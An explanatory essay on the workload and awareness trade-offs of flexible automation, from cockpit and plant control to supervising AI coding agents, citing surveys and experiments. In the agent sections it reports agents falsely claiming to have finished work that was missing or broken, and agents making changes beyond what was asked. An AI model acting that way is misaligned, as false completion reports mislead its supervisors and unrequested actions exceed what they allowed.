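A designer can reduce the work of running a flexible system by letting the machine make more of the decisions, shortening the instructions it needs, or giving the operator fewer modes to track. But some of that work keeps the operator aware of the situation, and an operator who no longer does it may be slower to notice a failure. The designer therefore has to weigh the work saved against the awareness lost.

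### Who changes the division of work

According to Johnson (2025), a central design choice is who can change the division of work, and when. With adaptable automation, the operator decides, but Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* that each change takes time and attention that a busy operator may not have. With adaptive automation, the system decides, so the operator doesn't have to ask, but an unexpected change can be distracting or confusing.

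Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between the operator's workload, the machine's unpredictability, and what the person and machine can do together. Suppose a planner can send an aircraft to a target by any of eight routes, and the operator has no idea which it will choose. By Sheridan's measure, the operator has 3 bits of uncertainty. The operator can remove it by choosing the route, but that takes work. Choosing only a general direction might take less work and leave two possible routes, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A planner with only one route would be predictable and require no choice from the operator, but it would be useless if bad weather closed that route.

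The operator could also let the planner choose the route and then read it from a display. This is easier than comparing eight routes, but it still takes some attention. The operator can avoid both only if it doesn't matter which route the aircraft takes.

Kidwell and colleagues compared adaptable with adaptive automation in the experiment mentioned earlier. Students supervised several simulated vehicles, with duties that included analysing images, detecting targets and planning routes. In some trials, they could change the level of automation for image analysis whenever they liked. In others, the system changed it in response to their performance. O'Hara and Higgins report that controlling the changes raised the students' confidence as well as their performance and workload. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that making these decisions kept the students in the loop and made the system more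 predictable.

The gains were small and did not extend to every task, according to *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a summary of work at the US Air Force laboratory that ran the experiment. Students who controlled the changes did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse images. The better detection suggests that they were more alert, although it does not directly measure situation awareness. Both systems were flexible, so the experiment does not show whether either took more work than fixed automation.

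Personality also affected which level of automation students chose. Highly extraverted students chose the highest level, where they only had to respond to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted students chose a middle level, where the system needed their consent before acting. Two people doing the same job with adaptable automation might therefore have different workloads, and perhaps different awareness. An employer could reduce these differences by recommending a level for each situation.

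A mixed scheme might combine the advantages of both kinds of automation. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, such a scheme improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios. However, Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, attributed these benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation. Workload may therefore have fallen because operators were less involved, which could leave them worse prepared for a failure.

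Participants said they preferred the changes they had commanded themselves. They felt more in control, and some of the system's unexpected changes had confused them. Inagaki and Sheridan, whom O'Hara and Higgins cite, suggest that operators may accept a machine taking over when they have failed to act, but may object when it stops them from doing something they want to do. A designer could therefore let the system step in if the operator misses an urgent action, and leave other changes to the operator. The operator would have fewer changes to track, but would still need to know when the system might step in.

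### Delegating with a playbook

Miller's Playbook, the delegation interface from the RoboFlag experiments, relies on a task hierarchy that the operator and the software share. Miller divides the "Overfly Target" command into four stages: getting an aircraft airborne, flying to the target, photographing it, and a final stage. The flight is further divided into waypoints.

If the route has six waypoints, the operator can give one command at the top level, four at the middle level, or nine to specify every waypoint (six for the waypoints and three for the other stages). The single command also spares the operator the work of choosing an aircraft and a route.

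The operator still has to know what the single command allows the software to do. The software can launch an aircraft or requisition one that is already flying. An operator who didn't know about the second method might be surprised to see an aircraft leave another job. To prevent this, the operator could name the aircraft and leave the rest of the plan to the software. Specifying every waypoint takes the most work, but it gives the operator the most reason to study the terrain along the route.

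Miller describes five ways to delegate. The table applies them to an invented photography flight.

| What the operator gives | Example | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get a photograph of the target by noon | Achieve the goal by any available method |
| A plan | Take off, fly to the target, photograph it and return | Follow the plan, whatever the outcome |
| Things to avoid | Do not fly through the valley | Avoid them if possible |
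| Things to include | Pass over the lake | Include them if possible |
| A policy | Punctuality matters more than saving fuel | Choose the actions with the best expected value |

With any of the first four, the software should report when it cannot comply. But an operator who gives a goal still has to check that the software's method is acceptable, and one who gives a plan has to check that it will achieve its purpose.

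A policy assigns points to outcomes, and the software adds them up to compare its options. Suppose arriving on time adds 10 points and flying through the valley subtracts 15. A punctual route through the valley scores 10 − 15 = −5, and a late route around it scores 0, so the software goes around. If flying through the valley subtracts only 8 points, the punctual route scores 2 and the software goes through. The operator can set a policy during a quiet period. This is useful because people do not plan ahead when they are very busy, as Tulga and Sheridan found in a study that Feigh and colleagues cite. But a small change in one point value can change the route, so predicting what the software will do may take some work.

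The operator also decides how much authority to hand over. Miller's levels include the following five.

| Authority | What the software may do | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Suggest a course of action | Choose a course and decide who will carry it out |
| Approval | Make a plan and carry it out once approved | Judge the plan before it starts |
| Override | Act unless the operator intervenes | Watch closely enough to intervene in time |
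| Inform | Act and report what it did | Read the report and deal with the results |
| Full | Act without reporting | Find out what happened, if it matters |

Giving the automation more authority usually saves the operator more work, and Miller argues that delegating without giving it any authority saves none. But the level that requires the least work may also leave the operator least aware. "Override" can be demanding if there is little time to intervene, and Miller warns that a late intervention might make the system unstable. "Approval" gives the operator time to think, but it helps awareness only if the operator examines the plan.

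Since the level of automation can differ between stages, default levels save the operator from choosing one every time. For example, military rules might require a person to approve every weapons release, while some flight-control commands might run without any chance for a person to approve them.

Playbook can also check whether a plan is feasible. If the operator picks a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner is supposed to report that it cannot make a workable plan. The operator then has less to calculate, but also less reason to think about fuel. But Miller writes that supervisors must still know what their subordinates can and cannot do, and give more explicit instructions or closer oversight when in doubt. The automation may therefore save a new operator less work than an experienced one.

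A later interface called FLEX-IT applied the same idea to remotely piloted aircraft. The operator could fly by hand, speak a command for a whole play, or use control modes in between. Nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft gave it promising reviews after trying storyboards and a demonstration. In a small experiment with one of the intermediate modes, participants drew an aircraft's future path as a flexible line on a map, typically in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun report an estimated 90% saving in attention compared with manual control, based on the time needed to fly the same paths. A simple autopilot would also have saved much of that time.

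O'Hara and Higgins note that operators more often want to delegate part of a task, such as gathering information, than the whole task. An experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2005) supports this approach. Students did a simulated air traffic control task with automation that switched on when their performance on a secondary task indicated a high workload. They performed better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. Dividing a task this way could relieve operators of routine work while leaving them the decisions that require an understanding of the situation.

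### Fewer modes and fewer changes

Removing modes gives the operator less to learn and track. O'Hara and Higgins cite a review by Mosier and colleagues, who found that operators do not monitor mode changes well and often do not know one has happened. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that a system can have too many configurations, but they found no research establishing how many is too many.

Using the same level of authority across stages can help as much as removing modes. In Miller's example, a policy that fixes the authority for two of the four stages reduces the possible arrangements from 2,401 to 7² = 49. Requiring all four stages to use the same level leaves only seven. The operator can still choose any level, but cannot give the software more authority in one stage than in another.

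The Air Force laboratory tested a similar kind of consistency. Participants assigned new imaging tasks to several simulated aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes, with either low or high automation for each step. On average, they finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels. In a follow-up experiment with more difficult work, participants also performed better when levels were similar across several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun interpret the results as evidence that mixed levels led to mode errors.

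But a high level of automation for every task isn't necessarily safe. In the follow-up experiment, participants with high automation became complacent about routing and missed an error that came after a series of reliable trials. An unreliable routing aid did less harm with low automation, when participants were more involved. A designer might therefore do better to use a moderate level for every task than to raise them all to the highest level in use.

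General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has an automation system with only three levels for normal operations. The operator can work by hand, work by hand with guidance, or let the system carry out the actions. The system never changes safety equipment itself, but prompts the operator to do so. If it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor, it returns to manual operation. This rule is easy to learn and makes clear who is in control, but it may give operators extra work at one of the busiest moments.

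Feigh and colleagues warn against changing how a system interacts with its operator, because people build their mental models around consistent behaviour. If a system usually asks for consent but sometimes acts unless the operator objects, an operator who waits for a question may miss the chance to object. The harm from this inconsistency may outweigh the few seconds saved by not asking.

The automation should also change infrequently. Suppose an aid turns on when an operator's score falls below 50 and turns off when the score rises above 50. If the aid is off at first and the score over six minutes is 52, 48, 51, 49, 53 and 47, the aid switches five times. If it instead turns on below 45 and off above 55, it doesn't switch at all, but an operator who stays at 46 gets no help. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggested another solution, delaying each change slightly to make sure the new conditions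 will last.

The thresholds for raising and lowering automation can also differ. In one of the Air Force laboratory's experiments, an adaptive system raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. The researchers worried that this would make participants complacent, so in the next experiment they made it easier for the system to reduce automation than to increase it. This helped keep participants at a lower level of automation, and they still analysed images faster and more accurately than participants with fixed automation.

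The timing of such changes may not matter much. A third experiment, with 24 participants, compared changes based on performance with changes at set times. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, even though the group with performance-based changes had more of them. The changes may have helped by renewing participants' attention, in which case occasional scheduled changes might be enough. However, 24 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from timing changes according to performance.

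### Displays that show what the automation is doing

An operator has less to keep track of if the display shows which mode is active and what the machine will do next. Researchers call this transparency, a term that also covers showing the reasons for the machine's choices. O'Hara and Higgins cite several studies in which displays showed too little about the automation's goals, activities and performance. They also cite evidence that operators detect failures better when they can easily see what the automation is doing, especially on displays that require little attention.

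More information can also add work and even reduce awareness, as Vogl and colleagues found with aviators. Reading an explanation takes attention away from the situation, and the operator may not need the information to make a decision.

A better display can raise workload even if each glance takes less effort. Suppose an operator needs 6 seconds to work out the active mode and does so 10 times an hour, for a total of 60 seconds. If a new display cuts each check to 2 seconds but the operator now checks 40 times an hour, the total rises to 80 seconds. However, the operator is less likely to miss a mode change. Researchers who measured only workload would conclude that the display had made things worse.

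A display is more likely to save work if it replaces other displays. The Air Force laboratory tested a timeline that combined information about several aircraft and let the operator give commands in the same window. Without it, participants had to use several windows, mainly by selecting symbols on a map. With the timeline, they did better on all 12 types of task, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. They also did better on secondary tasks in other windows, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

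In another experiment, the laboratory slowed a display to help operators understand it. Participants had to switch between cameras on two aircraft that were far apart. An instant switch gave them no view of the area around the second aircraft. The alternative took several seconds, zooming out to a simulated view from about 12,000 feet and then in on the new scene. This helped participants decide where to point the camera. The results also favoured letting participants move the high-altitude view themselves and decide when to zoom in. The extra control took some effort, but it let them look for landmarks.

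Designers can also reduce interruptions. Modern airliners routinely hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing, and an experimental system for soldiers held less urgent messages during busy periods until the soldier asked for them. Feigh and colleagues cite models that predicted with 78% accuracy whether a person could be interrupted. A system using such a model would be wrong about one time in five, and might then delay an important message or interrupt at a bad time. Feigh and colleagues also caution that helping someone concentrate on one urgent task may reduce their awareness of others.

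The automation's current mode and next action are good candidates for permanent display, because the operator needs them to predict what the automation will do. The reasons for its actions may be more useful on request, or when it does something unusual. A designer could check whether a display is worth its space by testing how well operators predict the automation's next action with and without the display.

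### Training with different levels of automation

Training can make choosing and instructing easier while leaving both to the operator, so it reduces the operator's awareness only a little. However, it takes time. If operators need 30 minutes to practise each configuration, three would take an hour and a half, and the 49 left by the policy in the earlier example would take 24.5 hours.

Defining the configurations in advance can lower the operator's workload. O'Hara and Higgins explain that operators can then train for each one and learn exactly what they and the machine will do. Letting operators create new configurations during use allows them to match the automation more closely to the situation, but this may take a lot of work, and no training course can cover every combination.

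Varied practice may be more useful than long practice at one level, as it was for the trainees in Ryser's chemical-plant study. An experiment by McGarry and colleagues (2005) also suggests this. Participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy units and decide which friendly unit should engage each one. Automation helped with information in some parts of the battle and with decisions in others. When participants had help with decisions, they decided more accurately if they had just had help with information.

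The recommendations were imperfect, and participants may have become better at judging them after working through the information themselves. A training course could likewise have trainees interpret the information at first and introduce recommendations later. But McGarry and colleagues changed the automation during a single exercise, so their result does not show how long the benefit would last.

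Practice should also include failures. O'Hara and Higgins recommend simulator training in which operators see the automation fail and learn to recognise failures, recover from them and switch to backup systems. This is particularly useful for flexible systems, because a failure may look different in each mode, and operators who know every normal procedure may still not recognise it.

Even after training, some people use automation better than others. Saqer and colleagues (2011) had students use automated aids in a simulated air-defence task, and found that students with greater working memory capacity used the aids more effectively. Working memory capacity is the ability to hold and use information in mind for a short time. A designer who tests a system only on its most capable users may therefore underestimate how much work the system takes to use.

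### When to keep the system simple

The most direct way to avoid the work of flexible automation is to use a simple system instead. This may be the better choice when conditions are stable, the operator can easily notice a failure, and noticing it late does little harm. Under stable conditions, a simple system will probably not need enough help to make it more work than a flexible one. If failures are mild or obvious, extra awareness is also worth less.

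Suppose a flexible greenhouse controller takes 10 more minutes of attention a day than a simple one, or about 42 hours over 250 working days. If the grower's extra involvement prevents two failures a year that would each have taken 3 hours to fix, the grower spends 42 hours to save 6. If each failure would have destroyed a crop and taken 30 hours to fix, the grower would save 60 hours, and the flexible controller would be worth having. An alarm on the simple controller might prevent the same losses with less effort.

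The argument for simplicity is weaker when the work varies. The French utility Électricité de France built a prototype control system called FITNESS, which ran on a plant simulator. Its design was based on the principle that fixed levels of automation cause problems for operators because the demands on them change. Operators could choose how much of a procedure to automate and carry out some steps by hand. O'Hara and Higgins describe the prototype but do not compare it with a fixed system. The principle is plausible for a power station that has to start up, shut down and deal with faults, but much less plausible for a pump that does the same thing every day.

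An employer who wants operators to stay aware can also keep the simple system and have them occasionally do the job by hand. The 1996 flight-simulation experiment suggests this could help them detect failures. But *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* describes regular switching between manual and automatic control as a problematic long-term strategy, because each handover has a negative effect. Operators could reduce that effect by practising in quiet periods, or in a simulator if a mistake on the real system would be dangerous.

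A designer who expects conditions to change only occasionally could make a flexible system behave like a simple one most of the time. It would start in one default mode, stay there until the operator chose another, and return to it with a single command. The operator could ignore the other modes under normal conditions, but would still need enough practice to use them when conditions changed.

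## Whether the same holds for people who supervise AI agents

A designer can reduce a flight computer's modes to a few, but an AI agent, a language model with tools for taking actions such as running code or sending email, accepts almost any instruction its supervisor can put into words.

Suppose a small company receives 100 invoices a week by email. A fixed script could save every attachment with "invoice" in its name in that month's folder. An agent could do the same job if told to "file the new invoices and sort out anything that looks wrong".

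That instruction takes a few seconds to write and needs no special format, unlike an entry in a flight computer, but predicting the result is harder. An agent that finds a wrong total might take "sort out" to mean leaving a note, emailing the supplier or changing the company's accounts, when the supervisor may have wanted only the note.

An AI agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the instruction, the files it finds and what it has already done. Nobody can therefore list its modes in a manual, as they can for a flight computer, or check them with a method like Degani and Heymann's. The supervisor has to learn from experience what the agent does well, how it interprets vague instructions and when it will stop to ask.

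Agents have ordinary settings too. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Users of coding agents can often choose the underlying language model as well. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used such agents and found that 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task and 41% used different models at different stages of their work. These supervisors have settings to choose and track, as well as behaviour that no list of settings covers.

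Learning from experience can take a long time. Suppose the agent handles ten foreign-currency invoices without a mistake. An agent that got each invoice right only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten successes are a weak reason to stop checking. They are even weaker evidence about other kinds of invoice, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

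### Uneven ability

An agent can be good at one task and poor at another that seems similar. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models for users.

A supervisor can treat two kinds of task alike only if the agent is reliable enough at both to need the same amount of checking. If the agent's success rates on the two tasks differ but average 50%, the supervisor has to learn both rates, rather than the single rate they would have to learn if the agent succeeded 50% of the time at each.

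The following calculation shows when delegation saves time. Suppose either task takes 60 minutes by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work take 20. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the supervisor redoes every failure by hand, the average time is

20 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes

This gives 35 minutes for a set of tests and 65 for a repair. The break-even point is *p* = 1/3, so the supervisor should delegate the tests and make the repairs by hand. Delegating both would lose only 5 minutes on each repair, provided the supervisor caught every failure. But a supervisor who had come to trust the agent's tests might check its repairs less carefully, even though three-quarters of them would be faulty.

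When developers in Wu's survey chose to work without an agent, 59% did so because it would be faster or easier to do the task themselves, and 38% because guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Kirlik's helicopter operators may have left the autopilot off for similar reasons.

A supervisor cannot tell from an agent's high overall score which tasks it will fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

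### Workload and tiredness

In Wu's survey from August and September 2026, 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said the same of the mental effort of their tasks. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all the developers gave such ratings while also reporting a lighter workload.

| Supervision activity | Developers who found it very or extremely demanding |
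|---|---|
| Reading and checking code that was not their own | 59% |
| Keeping track of what had changed in different files or sessions, or between agents | 58% |
| Not being sure that the output was right and nothing was missing | 57% |

These answers are compatible, because a job can shrink while the remaining parts get harder. The developers were probably comparing agents with writing code themselves, so their answers support the idea that flexible automation takes less work than doing the job by hand. They don't show whether it takes more work than simple automation. The survey also left out anyone who had given up on agents.

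A field study that asked about individual tasks gave a less favourable result. In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues followed 21 developers at the software company SAP for four days in 2025. The developers recorded each task, whether they had used generative AI, and how mentally demanding it was on a seven-point scale. Tasks with AI scored about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers accounted for the type and length of each task. Each extra minute went with an increase of only 0.007 points, so the difference between tasks with and without AI was as large as that expected from more than two extra hours on a task.

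The developers may have turned to AI for harder tasks, which would explain some of the difference. The tools they used most at work were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and the study did not separate agents from simpler uses of AI. Like Wu's survey, it also compared work done with AI to work done without it. But the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort overall. So people's general impressions can differ from their ratings of particular tasks, which is a reason for caution about the 83% in Wu's survey.

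Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also had the developers wear wristbands, hoping for a measure that did not depend on the developers' own judgement. Heart rate and skin conductance added almost no information about the ratings once the researchers accounted for the type of task, its length and whether the developer had used AI.

*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose AI needed less. Fatigue is a different measure from workload, since an easy job can be tiring if it goes on long enough. The comparison is useful because both groups used AI, but the workers who supervised it closely may also have had harder jobs.

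Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced "brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. ITPro puts the share at 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. These are shares of people who had ever felt this way, so they don't show how much effort a typical hour of supervision takes.

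### Hours and speed

According to a later report by Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Hours of use are a poor measure of workload, because people might spend them concentrating hard or waiting for the agent to finish. Time saved is an equally poor measure, because a developer can finish sooner and still find each hour more demanding.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trials of how AI affects developers' speed. IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes the first, in which 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from their own projects and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Wu and colleagues note that they still believed AI had made them faster. People surveyed about how much AI helps them could make similar mistakes.

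*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which began in August 2025. Ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

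The true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason. Some had trouble recording their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent was running.

### Agents compared with simpler tools

None of these studies compares an agent with a fixed script on the same job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer because it estimates the effects of coding assistants and agents separately. An assistant answers questions in a chat window or suggests code as a person types, while an agent can carry out a long task largely by itself. The study used work records from 718 firms and compared those that adopted each tool early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

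| Measure of coding | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |

Finished software did not increase significantly with either tool, and for agents the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap with agents to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. A Czech news report on the study, Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá*, adds that average review time rose by 49%, comments by 35% and the share of staff involved in reviewing by 14%.

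If reviewers were working for all of that time, total reviewing time would have risen by about 83%, since 1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.83. With 14% more reviewers, each would have spent about 61% more time reviewing. But the time may include code waiting in a queue, so the real increase could be much smaller.

This is some evidence that a more flexible tool creates more checking, and that much of it may fall on colleagues who never instructed the agent. It is weaker evidence for the paradox. A coding assistant is not simple automation, because its suggestions are also hard to predict. The extra reviewing may come from the amount of code instead of the agent's flexibility, since a fixed program that generated 23% more submissions would also give reviewers more to read. Chen and Stratton did not ask the reviewers how hard they found the work.

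### Approving and interrupting an agent

Supervisors can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and interrupt if something goes wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

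Approving every action becomes less practical as a task grows. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies built on its models and estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

An approval is useful only if the supervisor looks at what the agent is about to do. In Wu's survey, 64% of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Often approving at least one type without close review was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%), and the difference was not significant.

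Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, so these figures don't measure mistakes. But they suggest that approval requests can interrupt a supervisor without making them more aware of what the agent is doing, like a checkpoint where a plant operator only presses "continue".

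Two people supervising the same agent may also have very different workloads. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for about 2%.

### Understanding what the agent made

A developer who writes a program by hand has to think through how it works, but a supervisor can accept a working program without doing so. Half of the developers in Wu's survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More than half found it difficult to review large changes, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Over two-thirds agreed that agents produced too much code to read line by line.

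Extra involvement does not always keep an operator aware. A supervisor can spend a day instructing an agent, answering its questions and reading its reports without getting a good picture of the program. Choosing between two designs would probably help the supervisor understand it more than approving 50 small actions. The survey did not test developers' understanding, though, for example by asking them what a piece of code does.

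The problem may grow when one person runs several agents. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of review. If switching between agents took no effort, one supervisor could keep (10 + 3)/3 ≈ 4.3 of them busy, or four in practice. Doubling both the working time and the review time would leave that number unchanged. If 20 minutes of work needed only 4 minutes of review, the supervisor could manage six agents. Longer independent runs therefore let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows by a smaller proportion than working time.

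Real supervisors also have to remember what each agent is doing. The developers who found it most demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.24). They were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (0.34). Axios reports that people using several AI tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk of "brain fry". These are associations, so the cause may be that busy people run more agents.

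### Agent behaviour that could ease supervision

When an agent handles similar requests in the same way, its supervisor can reuse what they have learned about it. Even a consistent mistake is easier to manage than an occasional one, because the supervisor knows where to look. If the agent always misreads dates on foreign invoices, the supervisor can check those dates and leave the rest unchecked.

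Accurate reports could save much more time. Suppose five of the company's 100 weekly invoices contain errors. The script files all 100, but someone still has to spend 30 seconds checking each invoice and 2 minutes on each one with an error, for a total of 60 minutes. If the agent reliably reports every error and what it did about it, the supervisor needs only 10 minutes to check those five. If the reports are unreliable, the supervisor has to check all 100 again, which takes 60 minutes, plus the time to undo anything the agent should not have done. If the company only wants its invoices filed, the script needs almost no attention, so the agent would probably be more work.

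In Wu's survey, 41% of the developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

A well-timed question from an agent can prevent a lot of rework, but too many questions add to the supervisor's work. If answering takes the supervisor 3 minutes and a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix, asking saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%. The agent therefore needs to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, the most common purpose was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

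An agent that does only what was asked gives its supervisor less to check. Unrequested changes are also easy to miss, because the supervisor has no reason to look for them. In Wu's survey, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, and 65% because it had misunderstood the task. Only 34% had done so to stop a risky command. Of the developers who had dealt with unrequested changes, 59% wanted the agent to check with them before departing from a plan, compared with 34% of the others.

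These results show what developers found troublesome and what they wanted. None of the studies changed one of the four behaviours and measured the effect on the supervisor's workload, so the expected reduction in work remains untested.

Researchers have tested a related change, making an agent's behaviour easier to see. *AgentStepper* (2026) introduces an interactive tool for finding faults in coding agents and compares participants who used it with a control group. Those with the tool reported lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index in all three tasks, with the largest differences in frustration and in how successful they felt. The participants were trying to find out why an agent had gone wrong, which is only part of a supervisor's job. The benefit also came from a separate tool, so the study does not show that an agent could achieve the same by reporting its own actions more clearly.

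Supervisors might also check less if mistakes were easier to undo. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more independence, two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to see, limit or reverse the agent's actions.

### Whether more capable agents need less supervision

The burden of supervising agents may be temporary, because more capable agents should misunderstand fewer instructions and leave fewer faults to correct. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks that now delay software after an agent writes it.

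Some evidence supports this view. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Among users generally, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although half of all runs still lasted less than about 45 seconds.

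For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the experiment was a small pilot with a single task, and it measured time rather than workload.

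Anthropic's staff may also have intervened less because they had learned to write better instructions, or because they paid less attention while the agent was running. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge whether each session had succeeded.

By the earlier formula, a supervisor whose agent succeeds 95% of the time would spend 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23 minutes on a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing and checking would take 20 of those minutes, so even a perfect agent would save only 3 more unless the supervisor also checked less. Checking less is sensible if failures are rare and quick to fix. But a supervisor who rarely sees a failure may also become worse at noticing one, as Bainbridge and Endsley warned about other kinds of automation.

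People may also use the time they save to take on more work. If a developer supervises each task in half the time but accepts twice as many tasks, they spend as long supervising as before and have more projects to keep in mind. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a US technology firm with 200 employees, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It found that AI tools increased employees' workload and led to more burnout.
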